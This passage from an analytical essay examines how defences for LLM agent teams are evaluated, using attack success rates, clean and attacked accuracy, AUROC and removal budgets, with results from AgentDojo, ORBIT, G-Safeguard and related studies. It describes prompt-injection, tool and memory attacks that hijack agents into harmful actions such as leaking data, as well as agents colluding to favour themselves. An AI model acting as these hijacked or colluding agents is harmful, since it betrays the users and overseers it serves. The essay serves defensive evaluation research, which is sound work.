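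Tool attacks need a different distinction, between attempted and completed harm. ORBIT's run-level rate excludes plans that no agent carries out, but propagation depth counts them at half weight. Two agents that only planned the act therefore add as much to the depth as one that did it. The half weight is a convention, and may be a poor one where planning does no harm and the act is irreversible. Reading the two measures together separates these cases. In a team of eight, a depth of 12.5% means that one agent acted alone if the attack succeeded at run level, or that two agents planned the act and stopped if it didn't.

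An agent can execute a harmful action without achieving the attacker's goal, as when the email with the address book bounces and the outsider receives nothing. ORBIT can also sort outcomes into four classes: refusal at the planning stage, refusal at the execution stage, harmful actions, and completion of the harmful task. An evaluator who counts only completed tasks will get a rate no higher than one who also counts harmful actions.

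In some settings, evaluators can measure the attacker's gain directly. In one ORBIT scenario, agents assign software tasks to developers while some of the agents collude to favour themselves. Hagag and colleagues compare the average reward of the colluding agents with that of the honest ones. Even with no defence, the colluders gained no measurable advantage with any model or topology tested. Counting every attempt to collude as a success would have suggested a lot of harm, and a defence could have lowered that rate without making anyone better off.

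### The floor of honest mistakes

If any wrong answer counts as a successful attack, the attack success rate includes errors that the benign agents would have made anyway. Removing every attacker therefore won't bring the rate to zero unless the remaining agents make no mistakes.

This floor can be high. In Miao and colleagues' results for the prompt attack on CommonsenseQA, G-Safeguard had an AUROC of 100% in chains, so with a removal budget of three it isolated exactly the three attackers every time. Its ASR@3 was still 19.33%. When Pan and colleagues reran the comparison, they got an AUROC of 100% and an ASR@3 of 19.67%.

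Most of that remainder looks like mistakes the agents would have made without an attack. It hardly changes as the agents talk, going from 18.7% after round 1 to 19.3% after round 3. It also depends little on which agents talk to each other. Across the four topologies, G-Safeguard's ASR@3 stays between 18.67% and 19.33%, while the undefended rate ranges from 33.00% to 50.33%. Harm that spread through messages would probably vary more. The memory version of CommonsenseQA supports the same reading. Without an attack, teams answered 90% of the questions correctly in the prompt version and 100% in the memory version, and G-Safeguard's ASR@3 was far lower in the memory version, between 1.67% and 7.67%.

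Honest mistakes don't explain all the attack success that remains under a defence. In the tool attack on chains, G-Safeguard also had an AUROC of 100%, but its ASR@3 was 10.24%. A benign agent is less likely to misuse a tool by accident than to get a quiz question wrong, so some of those agents may have picked up the behaviour from an attacker before the defence cut the attacker off.

The floor of honest errors makes defences look less effective than they are, and makes the differences between them look smaller. In chains under the prompt attack, ASR@3 was 42.33% with no defence and 23.67% with BlindGuard, a reduction of 44%. If G-Safeguard's 19.33% is the honest error rate, the attack accounted for 23 percentage points without a defence and 4.3 with BlindGuard, a reduction of 81%.

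Subtraction is the simplest correction. A slightly better one allows for the fact that an attack can only spoil answers that would otherwise have been right. If $e$ is the error rate without an attack, and the attack never corrects a mistake by accident, then the share of good answers that it spoils is

$$\frac{\text{ASR} - e}{1 - e}$$

For the chain results this gives 29% with no defence and 5% with BlindGuard.

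Wang and colleagues describe G-Safeguard as blocking 12.50% to 33.23% of "infections" in chains on MMLU. Usual terms like this tend to hide a problem with tests that only check for wrong answers, which count an agent that misremembers a fact as if an attacker had misled it.

Readers can make the correction only if a paper reports the error rate without an attack. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods that audit agents, reports the score of a trivial method beside the other scores on each test. In its test for excessive permissions, a rule that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.601, while a purpose-built scanner gets only 0.654. A paper on agent teams could similarly report the no-attack error rate beside every ASR, as could a shared platform such as *GAMMAF* (2026), which generates conversations between agents and benchmarks defences on them.

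The no-attack rate must use the same unit as the ASR. Miao and colleagues' clean accuracy of 90% is for the team's majority answer, so the team's error rate is 10%. This shouldn't be subtracted from an agent-level ASR, because a vote corrects many individual mistakes and more than 10% of the agents may have been wrong. The clean runs should also use the same questions, model, topology and round as the attacked runs. Ideally the evaluator would repeat the clean runs with the defence on and off, since a defence that isolates benign agents can change the number of honest mistakes.

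Run-level rates also need a comparison with attack-free runs, because agents sometimes do harmful things without any attacker. ORBIT's desktop scenarios include tasks for measuring this behaviour.

The correction adds some uncertainty. An honest error rate of 19.33% from 60 questions has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points if the five agents err independently, and about 5.1 if they are always right or wrong together. The true standard error is probably between the two, since several agents can get the same hard question wrong. The 4.3 points that BlindGuard leaves above the floor are 13 answers out of 300, so these results can't establish whether any of the attack's effect got past it.

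## What task accuracy counts

Task accuracy is the share of tasks the team gets right, and evaluators usually judge this by the team's final answer. An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows whether an attack was running and whether the defence was on. A full evaluation therefore measures accuracy under all four combinations of these conditions, with the same tasks, model and topology each time.

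### Four measurements and three differences

| | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (clean accuracy) | $C_{\text{off}}$ | $C_{\text{on}}$ |
| Attack running (accuracy under attack) | $U_{\text{off}}$ | $U_{\text{on}}$ |

Three differences between these cells have a direct meaning:

- $C_{\text{off}} - U_{\text{off}}$ is the damage that the attack does to an undefended team.
- $U_{\text{on}} - U_{\text{off}}$ is the recovery, or how much accuracy the defence restores during an attack.
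- $C_{\text{off}} - C_{\text{on}}$ is the cost of running the defence when nobody is attacking.

The damage figure also removes the floor of honest mistakes, because the team makes those with or without an attack.

Papers often compare a defended team under attack with an undefended team that nobody attacks. The gap between those two cells has two parts:

$$C_{\text{off}} - U_{\text{on}} = (C_{\text{off}} - C_{\text{on}}) + (C_{\text{on}} - U_{\text{on}})$$

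The first part is the harm done by the defence itself, and the second is the harm that the attack still does with the defence on. Without $C_{\text{on}}$, a reader can't separate the two, and so can't tell how to adjust the defence. The operator should raise its threshold if it silences too many good agents and lower it if too many attackers get through.

The missing cell is especially important when a defence has a removal budget. A defence that always isolates three agents may isolate exactly the three attackers in every attacked run, but in a clean run it isolates three useful agents, and only $C_{\text{on}}$ measures the effect on the team's work.

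### AgentDojo's terms and their use in 2026

Much of the vocabulary for these cells comes from tests of single agents. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, gave agents 97 tasks such as managing email or paying a bill. The attacker hides instructions in data that the agent's tools return, for example in a web page. Pairing user tasks with attacker goals produced 629 security cases, which the benchmark scores in three ways:

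- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves with no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task "without any adversarial side effects". Its complement is the untargeted ASR.
- Targeted ASR is the share of security cases in which the attacker reaches its goal.

Benign utility is another name for clean accuracy, and utility under attack is another name for accuracy under attack. Neither can be inferred from the targeted ASR. With no added defence, GPT-4o's accuracy fell 19 percentage points under attack, from 69.00% to 50.08%, and the attacker reached its goal in 47.69% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost more accuracy, falling 27 points from 78.22% to 51.19%, even though the attacker succeeded less often, in 33.86% of cases.

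The clean figures are less certain than they look. GPT-4o's 69.00% equals 434/629, and no whole number of tasks out of 97 gives that percentage, so the benchmark seems to weight each user task by the number of security cases that include it. This weighting keeps the clean and attacked figures comparable. However, the published margin of ±3.6 points is calculated as if the 629 cases were independent, when they contain only 97 different user tasks. A margin based on 97 tasks would be about ±9 points.

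*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports all four cells for AuthGraph, a defence for single agents. AuthGraph uses the user's request alone to work out which tool calls the task should need and where their inputs should come from, then blocks calls that deviate from this plan. The table gives its results on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. It also includes one result for Progent, a rival defence that uses written rules to allow or forbid each tool call. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

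| Defence, model and benchmark | $C_{\text{off}}$ | $U_{\text{off}}$ | $C_{\text{on}}$ | $U_{\text{on}}$ | Damage | Recovery | Cost | ASR, defence off to on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuthGraph, GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 79 | 54 | 76 | 58 | 25 | 4 | 3 | 40 to 1 |
| AuthGraph, GPT-4o, AgentDyn | 53 | 55 | 51 | 47 | −2 | −8 | 2 | 39 to 2 |
| Progent, GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 73 | 43 | 64 | 3 | 30 | −40 | 9 | 17 to 2 |

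AuthGraph nearly eliminated successful attacks on AgentDojo, but task accuracy under attack rose by only 4 points, and on AgentDyn it fell by 8. Progent also cut the ASR to 2%, but the agent then finished almost none of its users' tasks during attacks. A likely reason is that agents often don't return to the user's task after the defence blocks a call. Some hijacked agents may also have been doing the user's task as well as the attacker's, so stopping the attack had less room to raise accuracy.

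The headline claim for AuthGraph is that it cuts the ASR from 40% to 1% "while maintaining 76% task completion rate". The 76% comes from runs with no attack. In the attacked runs, where the ASR was 1%, the agent solved 58% of tasks.

A defence can also raise clean accuracy. In the same tests, a simple defence that repeats the user's request after every tool call raised GPT-4o's from 79% to 84%. Debenedetti and colleagues had already seen several defences raise accuracy, and suggest that this happens because the defences put more emphasis on the original instructions.

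All four cells need to come from the same experiment. The two papers report clean accuracies of 69% and 79% for GPT-4o on AgentDojo with no added defence. Using the older baseline of 69% would make AuthGraph's 3-point drop in accuracy look like a 7-point gain.

### How accuracy and attack success are linked

On a question with one right answer, the team's answer is either correct, the attacker's target, or wrong in some other way. If $c$, $t$ and $w$ are the shares of questions in these groups, then

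$$c + t + w = 1$$

The targeted ASR is $t$, and the untargeted ASR is $t + w$, which equals $1 - c$. When the untargeted ASR and accuracy under attack are both computed from the team's answers, they sum to one, so reporting the second adds no information.

The targeted ASR adds information because $w$ can change. Suppose a team answers 100 questions under attack, first without a defence and then with one.

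| | Correct | Attacker's target | Wrong in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence off | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Defence on | 60 | 5 | 35 |

The targeted ASR falls by 35 points, from 40% to 5%, but accuracy rises by only 10 points. The other 25 questions have moved from the attacker's answer to some other wrong answer. This could happen if the defence isolates agents that held useful information, leaving the rest to guess. The untargeted ASR falls from 50% to 40%, which matches the gain in accuracy.

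Questions the team leaves unanswered belong in the third group. If 20 of the 35 were unanswered and the evaluator excluded them, accuracy with the defence on would appear to be 60/80, or 75%.

The three-way split can fail when agents use tools, because one run can complete both the user's task and the attacker's. In AgentDojo's main attack, the hidden message tells the agent to do the attacker's task first and then the user's, and GPT-4o's results suggest that it often did both. GPT-4o solved the user's task in 50.08% of runs under this attack, and the attack failed in 52.31% of runs. If no run had counted as a success for both sides, GPT-4o would have solved 96% of the user tasks in the runs where the attack failed, compared with only 69% when there was no attack at all. One AgentDojo table gives the targeted ASR as 57.7%, which would prove the overlap, but this is probably a misprint for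 47.7%, because 57.7% is higher than the rate for an attacker who picks the best of several attacks, including this one.

In tool tasks, accuracy under attack and targeted ASR can both be high, so evaluators need to check separately whether the user's goal and the attacker's goal were met.

### Agent errors and team answers in practice

Many papers on agent teams calculate ASR over individual agents and accuracy over team answers. The identity doesn't apply when the two measures count different things, but the figures can still come very close to satisfying it. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test. Its defence tries to distinguish the original attackers from "infected" agents, which started out benign and were then persuaded. It replaces the attackers with copies of a benign agent and uses a language model to rewrite the infected agents' answers.

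Zhou and colleagues report the agent-level ASR and the MAS defense success rate, which for prompt and memory attacks is the accuracy of the majority vote. The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini teams in random topologies under prompt attacks, with no defence, after three rounds.

| Test | Agents wrong (ASR@3), % | Team answers right, % | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 59.3 | 41.7 | 101.0 |
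| MMLU | 41.0 | 60.0 | 101.0 |
| GSM8K | 18.0 | 81.7 | 99.7 |

These sums need not be near 100. The percentages are consistent with 60 questions and five counted agents per question. If those five were also the voters, and a right answer needed three votes, at least three agents would be wrong whenever the team was wrong, and at most two whenever it was right. With 41.7% of team answers right, the share of wrong agents could be anywhere from 35% to 75%, and the sum from 77 to 117. The actual sums are close to 100 because agents on the same team were usually right or wrong together.

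Accuracy under attack added little to the comparison of defences. On CommonsenseQA, Zhou and colleagues compared seven defences and the undefended team. Ranking the eight by ASR or by accuracy gives almost the same order. Two defences tie on accuracy, and AgentSafe does better than no defence on ASR but not on accuracy.

Some rows depart from the pattern. With the larger model Qwen3-235B, the undefended CommonsenseQA figures add up to 96.0. The biggest gap is on MMLU with GPT-4o-mini, for a defence called Inspector in which an extra agent reviews and corrects messages. There, 19.2% of agents were wrong, yet the team was right on only 62.7% of questions. The two measures must have used different voters or different questions, because with five voters, that many wrong team answers would require at least 22.4% of agents to be wrong. The 62.7% equals 37/59, so at least one of the 60 questions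 may have been dropped.

For tool attacks, the second measure is the share of cases in which most agents resist the attack, rather than accuracy. AgentSafe scored 100% on it with Qwen3-235B, but a team that refused every request would also score 100%, because the measure doesn't track whether the agents completed the user's task.

When ASR and accuracy under attack move together like this, the third independent measurement is clean accuracy with the defence on. Zhou and colleagues don't report accuracy without an attack, so we can't tell from their results how INFA-Guard affects a team that isn't under attack. It could lower accuracy by replacing good agents. It could also raise accuracy, because it rewrites answers with GPT-4o, which is stronger than the GPT-4o-mini agents and is told to give the correct answer. Some of the accuracy that INFA-Guard restores under attack may therefore come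 from a better model answering the question. Comparing $C_{\text{on}}$ with $C_{\text{off}}$ would help separate that effect from the defence's success against attackers.

### What a majority vote can hide

Majority voting can keep task accuracy high despite many wrong answers if those answers are spread across questions. Suppose five benign agents answer ten questions under attack. With one defence, two agents are wrong on each question, so the right answer always wins three to two and accuracy is 100%. With another, all five agents are wrong on four questions and right on the other six, so accuracy is 60%. In both cases, 20 of the 50 answers are wrong and the agent-level ASR is 40%.

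The first team answers every question correctly, but it would get every question wrong if one more agent were persuaded. If it used one agent's answer instead of a vote, it would be wrong 40% of the time on average. The persuaded agents may also carry false claims in their memory into later tasks, where the team could vote for a wrong answer.

Because the team votes, accuracy also doesn't change in proportion to the number of agents a defence protects. With five agents, the team's answer to a question stays right if one or two are persuaded and is wrong if three or more are. A defence that reduces the number of persuaded agents from three to two therefore corrects the answer, while one that reduces it from five to three leaves it wrong. The agent-level ASR would fall in both cases, by 20 points in the first and 40 in the second.

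How much a vote hides depends on whether agents make mistakes independently. If each of five agents is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

In Zhou and colleagues' undefended GSM8K teams, 18.0% of agents were wrong. If their errors had been independent, the team's vote would have been wrong on only 4.4% of questions, but it was wrong on 18.3%, so voting corrected almost no errors. This is plausible for agents that share one model and read one another's answers, since they find the same questions hard and can be persuaded by the same argument. A team built from different models might stay accurate despite more harm to individual agents.

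### Finished tasks and correct answers

Some papers report a completion rate, which can be mistaken for accuracy. Xu and colleagues count a task as complete if the team produces a final output, "independent of answer correctness". They also report accuracy, so readers can compare the two on GSM8K under attack.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 90% | 63.9% |
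| BlindGuard | 84% | 58.1% |
| AcMAS | 100% | 81.3% |

With G-Safeguard, the team finished nine in ten tasks but got fewer than two in three right. If both figures cover the same runs and unfinished tasks count as wrong, about 71% of the team's finished answers were correct. An undefended, unattacked team got 82.8% right. If the G-Safeguard team's finished answers had been that accurate, its overall accuracy would have been 74.5%. Unfinished tasks would then explain about 8 points of the 19-point gap between the two teams, and wrong answers in finished tasks would explain the other 11.

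Completion rate is a poor measure of an attack that aims to produce wrong answers, because agents that agree on a wrong answer still produce an output. Without a defence, the attacked teams got 9.0% of GSM8K questions right. Xu and colleagues give no completion rate for those teams, but it could have been high.

Readers can't tell from a metric's name alone what it measures. Wang, Li and Tian report a 76% task completion rate, but that figure comes from AgentDojo, whose checks require the agent to solve the user's task correctly. It is not directly comparable with the 90% above, which counts finished tasks.

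Correctness also depends on the grader. A multiple-choice answer is easy to check. For HotPotQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, Xu and colleagues report both exact match and an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Their unattacked team scored 62.1 on exact match and 76.3 on F1. In the memory attacks, Zhou and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini judge whether an answer means the same as the reference. Debenedetti and colleagues use fixed code to check the agent's output and changes to its environment, such as the user's calendar, because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack a language-model judge.

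Xu and colleagues report accuracy for three of the four cells, omitting $C_{\text{on}}$, the clean accuracy with a defence running. This matters less for AcMAS on GSM8K, where $C_{\text{off}} - U_{\text{on}}$ is only 1.5 points. Unless the attack helps the defended team, the defence can't lower clean accuracy by more than that. The same gap for G-Safeguard is 18.9 points, and it is unclear from the published figures how much of it would remain without an attack.

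## Why better detection may not reduce harm

A detector only ranks agents. To reduce harm, the defence has to use that ranking to remove agents before false claims have spread, and the removals have to cut the links those claims would have travelled along. Better ranking usually helps, but a weak detector can sometimes reduce harm nearly as much as a strong one, and removals can come too late even when the detector is strong.

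### What a removal budget does by itself

If a defence removes three agents at random from a team of eight that includes three attackers, 10 of the 56 possible selections contain no attacker.

| Attackers removed | Ways to pick | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 18% |
| 1 | 30 | 54% |
| 2 | 15 | 27% |
| 3 | 1 | 2% |

A defence that removed agents at random would take out 1.125 attackers and 1.875 benign agents on average, and would remove at least one attacker in 82% of runs. Random removal would be a useful baseline, because researchers who compare a defence only with no defence credit its detector with any benefit that comes from cutting links at random. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Miao and colleagues include this baseline in their main tables.

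The same budget removes three benign agents on every clean run. However good the detector is, the defence removes at least two benign agents if there is one attacker, and leaves at least two attackers in place if there are five.

Miao and colleagues also ran a test with three attackers and a budget of two. The figures without a defence match those for the MMLU prompt attack, so this was probably the same test with a smaller budget. The table shows G-Safeguard's ASR@3 in percent.

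| Topology | No defence | Budget of two | Budget of three | Share of the benefit lost with the smaller budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 38.3 | 24.7 | 19.3 | 28% |
| Tree | 32.0 | 22.0 | 18.3 | 27% |
| Star | 39.0 | 27.0 | 17.3 | 45% |
| Random | 41.0 | 26.3 | 19.0 | 33% |

The smaller budget leaves at least one attacker connected even when the ranking is perfect. In a star network, this removes nearly half of the defence's benefit. Miao and colleagues point out that a missed attacker on the outside can send a false claim to the centre, which then passes it to everyone else.

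The same detector can lead to different attack success rates depending on whether it flags agents by a budget or a threshold. When Miao and colleagues replaced BlindGuard's budget of three with a threshold of 0.5, ASR@3 for the memory attack on CommonsenseQA rose from 8.67% to 15.00% in random topologies and from 9.33% to 15.67% in stars. It stayed at 7.00% in chains and fell from 7.67% to 6.67% in trees. This comparison favours the budget because the experimenters set it to the true number of attackers.

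### Which links a removal cuts

Removing agents at random can slow an attack because it breaks the paths between the others. In a one-way chain of eight agents, a claim that travels $d$ links involves $d+1$ agents. If the defence cuts all the links of three randomly chosen agents, the claim gets through only if none of the three is on its path. The probability of that is

$$P(d) = \binom{7-d}{3} \Big/ \binom{8}{3}$$

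This gives 36% for one link, 18% for two, 7% for three and 2% for four. No claim can travel five links, because that would take six connected agents and only five remain. Correct answers are blocked as often as false ones. A random graph may have several paths between the same two agents, so random cuts should be less likely to stop a claim.

In a star, every link connects to the central agent, so that agent matters far more than the rest. Suppose the attackers are the centre and two outer agents. A detector that flags both outer attackers and one benign outer agent has found two of the three attackers, but the malicious centre can still send messages to four benign agents. A detector that flags the centre and two benign outer agents has found only one attacker, but it stops all communication. AUROC gives each attacker equal weight, so it doesn't account for this difference.

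Even a false alarm can stop an attack. Miao and colleagues describe a team arranged as a star, in which BlindGuard wrongly flagged the central agent and cut its outgoing links. An attacker among the outer agents had already sent the central agent a false claim, and cutting the links kept that claim from spreading further. The cut links also kept the central agent from passing on good answers, so the team may lose useful work.

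### XG-Guard's results on both measures

Pan and colleagues' main results cover enough methods and settings to compare AUROC with ASR directly. They tested XG-Guard and five other methods under six attacks (three on prompts, one on tools and two on memory) in each of the four topologies, which makes 24 settings. Most tests used GPT-4o-mini agents, and smaller ones used DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Every method had a removal budget of three.

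The comparison includes BlindGuard, G-Safeguard and three general methods for finding anomalies in graphs. DOMINANT flags points that a neural network reconstructs poorly. PREM learns by contrasting normal examples with artificial abnormal ones, and TAM looks for points that differ from their neighbours. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Setting | Undefended ASR@3 | Method | AUROC | ASR@3 |
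|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, CommonsenseQA prompt attack | 43.00 | DOMINANT | 44.89 | 26.33 |
| | | G-Safeguard | 100.00 | 19.67 |
| Random, CommonsenseQA prompt attack | 38.00 | BlindGuard | 75.11 | 25.00 |
| | | XG-Guard | 90.67 | 25.00 |
| Star, GSM8K prompt attack | 15.00 | TAM | 71.11 | 9.67 |
| | | XG-Guard | 97.33 | 11.67 |
| Chain, CommonsenseQA memory attack | 21.33 | PREM | 55.56 | 42.00 |
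| | | XG-Guard | 90.67 | 2.67 |

In the chain topology under the prompt attack, DOMINANT ranked agents worse than chance, but it still reduced the attack success rate 71% as much as G-Safeguard, which ranked them perfectly. In the random topology, XG-Guard had a much higher AUROC than BlindGuard but was no better at reducing harm. On GSM8K in the star topology, XG-Guard left more harm than TAM did. In the memory attack, PREM ranked agents slightly better than chance, yet the attack success rate was almost twice as high as with no defence.

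Each setting has six methods, which make 15 pairs. In most pairs, the method with the higher AUROC also has the lower ASR@3. The table counts the pairs in which the method with the higher AUROC has the higher ASR@3.

| Attack | Chain | Tree | Star | Random | All topologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA prompt | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 of 60 |
| MMLU prompt | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 of 60 |
| GSM8K prompt | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 13 of 60 |
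| InjecAgent tool | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 of 60 |
| PoisonRAG memory | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 13 of 60 |
| CommonsenseQA memory | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 of 60 |
| All attacks | 13 of 90 | 12 of 90 | 14 of 90 | 9 of 90 | 48 of 360 |

The measures agree on 307 of the 360 pairs (85%) and disagree on 48, and the other five are tied on one measure. Large differences in AUROC are a fairly reliable guide to harm. Of the 203 pairs whose AUROCs differ by more than 20 percentage points, only eight are in the opposite order on ASR, compared with 40 of the 157 closer pairs.

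### The budget may already be in the AUROC

The AUROC figures look unusual. With 60 runs of eight agents each, an AUROC calculated within each team and then averaged could take any multiple of 1/900, or about 0.11 percentage points. But 135 of the 144 printed values are 20% plus a multiple of 1/225, a step four times as large. The nine exceptions are all for GSM8K, where a few failed runs could have changed the step size.

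This pattern would arise if the evaluators first labelled the three highest-scoring agents as malicious and everyone else as benign, then calculated AUROC from those labels. If $k$ of the three flagged agents are attackers, the true positive rate is $k/3$ and the false positive rate is $(3-k)/5$. By the earlier formula for a single operating point, the area is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{k}{3} + 1 - \frac{3-k}{5}\right) = 0.2 + \frac{4k}{15}$$

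Random removal catches 1.125 attackers on average, which gives an AUC of exactly 0.5. Miao and colleagues report figures that follow nearly the same pattern, and say they set the budget to three to keep the AUC calculation consistent.

Pan and colleagues' AUROC appears to measure how many attackers the defence removes, with the budget already included. This is an inference from the numbers, as they don't describe the calculation this way. If it is right, BlindGuard would have caught 124 of the 180 attackers across 60 runs in the random topology under the CommonsenseQA prompt attack, and XG-Guard would have caught 159. Under both defences, 75 of 300 benign agents ended up with wrong answers. Catching 35 more attackers would therefore have had no visible effect on ASR, and the choice of budget couldn't explain why.

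If the figures are ordinary AUROCs, the fixed budget could also explain the disagreements. Two detectors with similar AUROCs can catch different numbers of attackers among their top three agents, as in the earlier two-detector example.

### What could explain the disagreements

Pan and colleagues don't test why a better ranking sometimes leaves more harm. The explanations below are inferences from the published figures.

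Many of the disagreements could be noise. Pan and colleagues reran BlindGuard in the same 24 settings that Miao and colleagues had used, also with GPT-4o-mini. The two papers' ASR@3 figures for the same setting differ by a median of 3.5 percentage points. In the random topology under the CommonsenseQA prompt attack, BlindGuard's ASR@3 was 30.00% in the original paper and 25.00% in the rerun, although its AUROC was 75.11% both times. In 38 of the 48 disagreements, the two methods' ASRs are less than 3.5 points apart. Some of the differences between the papers may come from a change in the model or the set-up, but they still suggest that small gaps in ASR mean little.

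Honest errors keep ASR above zero even without attackers, which makes noise more important when comparing methods. With GSM8K in chains, the six methods' ASRs lie between 8.67% and 11.67%, a difference of about nine answers in 300. If most of those errors are ordinary arithmetic mistakes, removing more attackers won't reduce them much. A defence has more room to help against the tool attack, where ASR in chains ranges from 9.21% to 29.89%. In that setting, AUROC and ASR put all 15 pairs of methods in the same order.

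The effect of cutting links at random could explain why poor detectors do so well in chains. On the CommonsenseQA prompt attack, DOMINANT, PREM and TAM had AUROCs between 44% and 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so together they roughly test random removal. The next table compares their average ASR@3 with G-Safeguard's, and its last column repeats the calculation with Miao and colleagues' results.

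| Topology | Undefended | Average of the three | G-Safeguard | Share of G-Safeguard's reduction | Same share in Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 43.0 | 26.4 | 19.7 | 71% | 58% |
| Tree | 32.7 | 25.2 | 18.3 | 52% | 54% |
| Star | 47.0 | 35.0 | 18.3 | 42% | 53% |
| Random | 38.0 | 32.2 | 18.7 | 30% | 28% |

In both papers, near-random removal does best in chains, where one cut breaks the only path, and worst in random graphs, where a claim may have other routes. Much of the benefit in chains probably comes from having fewer links, though some may also come from the attackers that even random removal catches.

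On the PoisonRAG memory attack, DOMINANT has a higher AUROC than PREM but leaves more harm in all four topologies in both papers, which is too consistent to be noise alone. In Pan and colleagues' chain topology, for example, DOMINANT has an AUROC of 66.67% and an ASR@3 of 14.33%, while PREM has 58.67% and 7.00%. PREM may catch fewer attackers but happen to cut links that matter more. The published results don't include which agents each method removed, so this is a guess. The papers also share several authors and probably some code, so the same quirk in the test may affect both.

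### When a defence makes things worse

In 14 of Pan and colleagues' 144 combinations of method and setting, ASR@3 is higher with the defence than without it. Twelve of the 14 come from the memory attack on CommonsenseQA, where DOMINANT, PREM and TAM all raised ASR@3 in every topology. The increases range from about 14 to 23 percentage points, too large and consistent to be chance.

Removing benign agents could cause some of this. If the defence disconnects three agents and none are attackers, only two of the five benign agents stay connected, alongside all three attackers. Those two then receive mostly false claims. DOMINANT's AUROC of 32.89% in chains would mean that it caught only about one attacker every two runs, so it often left at least as many attackers as benign agents.

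But this doesn't explain PREM's result. If its AUROC of 55.56% comes from the top-three labels, PREM caught an average of 1.33 attackers per run, slightly more than random removal would, and left twice as many benign agents as attackers connected. Miao and colleagues also tested PREM against the memory attack in chains and found the opposite effect, with ASR@3 falling from 26.67% to 15.67%. PREM's AUROC was higher in their test, at 68.89%, but TAM also reduced the ASR, to 13.33%, with an AUROC of only 51.11%. A difference in the set-up probably explains the conflict, so Pan and colleagues' result is weak evidence that near-random removal generally increases harm.

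Task accuracy would help to show whether these changes affected the team's answers. Pan and colleagues name accuracy as their third measure, but plot it over the rounds for only one of the six attacks, the memory attack on CommonsenseQA. In that plot, XG-Guard keeps accuracy higher than the other methods that train without labelled attackers. This is also the attack on which XG-Guard does best, with a lower ASR@3 than G-Safeguard in all four topologies, even though G-Safeguard learned from labelled attacks. Pan and colleagues give no corresponding plot for the GSM8K prompt attack, where XG-Guard left more harm than TAM in the star topology.

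### Harm that has already been passed on

Even perfect detection may come after an attacker has persuaded, or "infected", other agents. Zhou and colleagues let attackers act for one round, then compared a defence that dealt only with the attackers with one that also dealt with infected agents. After three rounds, leaving the infected agents alone made the attack success rate 11% higher in the memory attack and 30% higher in the tool attack.

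Ranking an infected agent as highly suspicious can lower a detector's AUROC. The usual labels count only the original attackers as malicious, so an agent they have infected with a false claim counts as benign. Suppose a detector ranks one infected agent first, then the three attackers, then four uninfected agents. Three of the 15 malicious-benign pairs are then in the wrong order, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. If the evaluator counted all four agents spreading the claim as malicious, the AUROC would be 1. Removing the top three agents would still leave one attacker in the team, so the defence would have to remove four to get rid of every agent spreading the claim.

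Wang and colleagues' results suggest how much of the damage can remain. They measured ASR at the start of the conversation and after three rounds, with and without G-Safeguard. These are some of their results for chains, in percent.

| Model and attack | Start | Round 3, no defence | Round 3, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, CommonsenseQA prompt | 29.06 | 45.93 | 27.50 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70b, tool | 50.00 | 69.61 | 60.77 |
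| Claude 3.5 Haiku, memory | 11.11 | 50.88 | 38.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool | 5.83 | 20.83 | 29.16 |

With GPT-4o-mini, G-Safeguard kept the attack success rate from rising but hardly reduced it below its starting level, which probably includes mistakes agents would have made without an attack. With the LLaMA model, and in the memory attack with Claude, the rate still rose well above its starting level. In the tool attack with Claude, the rate was higher with G-Safeguard than without it, the only one of the 20 chain results where this happened. Some of the remaining harm could come from attackers that G-Safeguard missed, so we can't attribute all of it to what agents had already heard.

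A defence can also try to undo what an attacker has passed on. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that cutting links between agents disrupts useful messages and leaves contaminated agents unrepaired. Its defence keeps a separate record of each agent in each round, including the messages it received, its memory and what its tools returned, so that a false claim can be traced back through earlier rounds.

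1. A small graph model gives every record a risk score, based only on the agent's response.
2. A trained inspector agent starts from the records with the highest scores and follows the messages and memories that connect them to others. It stops when it judges that it has found the suspicious part of the conversation.
3. PropGuard checks which of these records are actually harmful. A harmful record with no harmful record leading into it counts as a source.
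4. It repairs the source, for example by cleaning a memory entry or running a tool again. It then replays the later steps that depended on that source, in their original order.

Yan and colleagues tested PropGuard on chains of agents. Under the CommonsenseQA prompt attack, ASR was 52.0% with no defence, 26.7% with G-Safeguard and 16.0% with PropGuard. Under the tool attack, the rates were 44.0%, 26.7% and 6.3%. The gaps between the two defences are consistent with a benefit from repairing what agents have already received, but PropGuard differs from G-Safeguard in how it detects harm as well. Its repairs may also correct ordinary mistakes unrelated to the attack.

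The lower agent-level rate didn't always help the whole team. In the same chain prompt test, PropGuard and G-Safeguard both had a task-level success rate of 75.0%. Replaying messages also can't undo a data leak or any other action outside the conversation.

### Harm before the alarm

For irreversible acts, the timing of detection can matter as much as its accuracy. In chains under the tool attack, Miao and colleagues found that 33.7% of undefended agents behaved wrongly after round 1 and 48.0% after round 3. If a defence with an AUROC of 1 raised its alarm after round 1 and stopped all further spread, it would prevent at most the last 14.3 percentage points, or about 30% of the harm seen in round 3. If each wrong act were a leak of private data, the other 70% of the leaks would already have happened.

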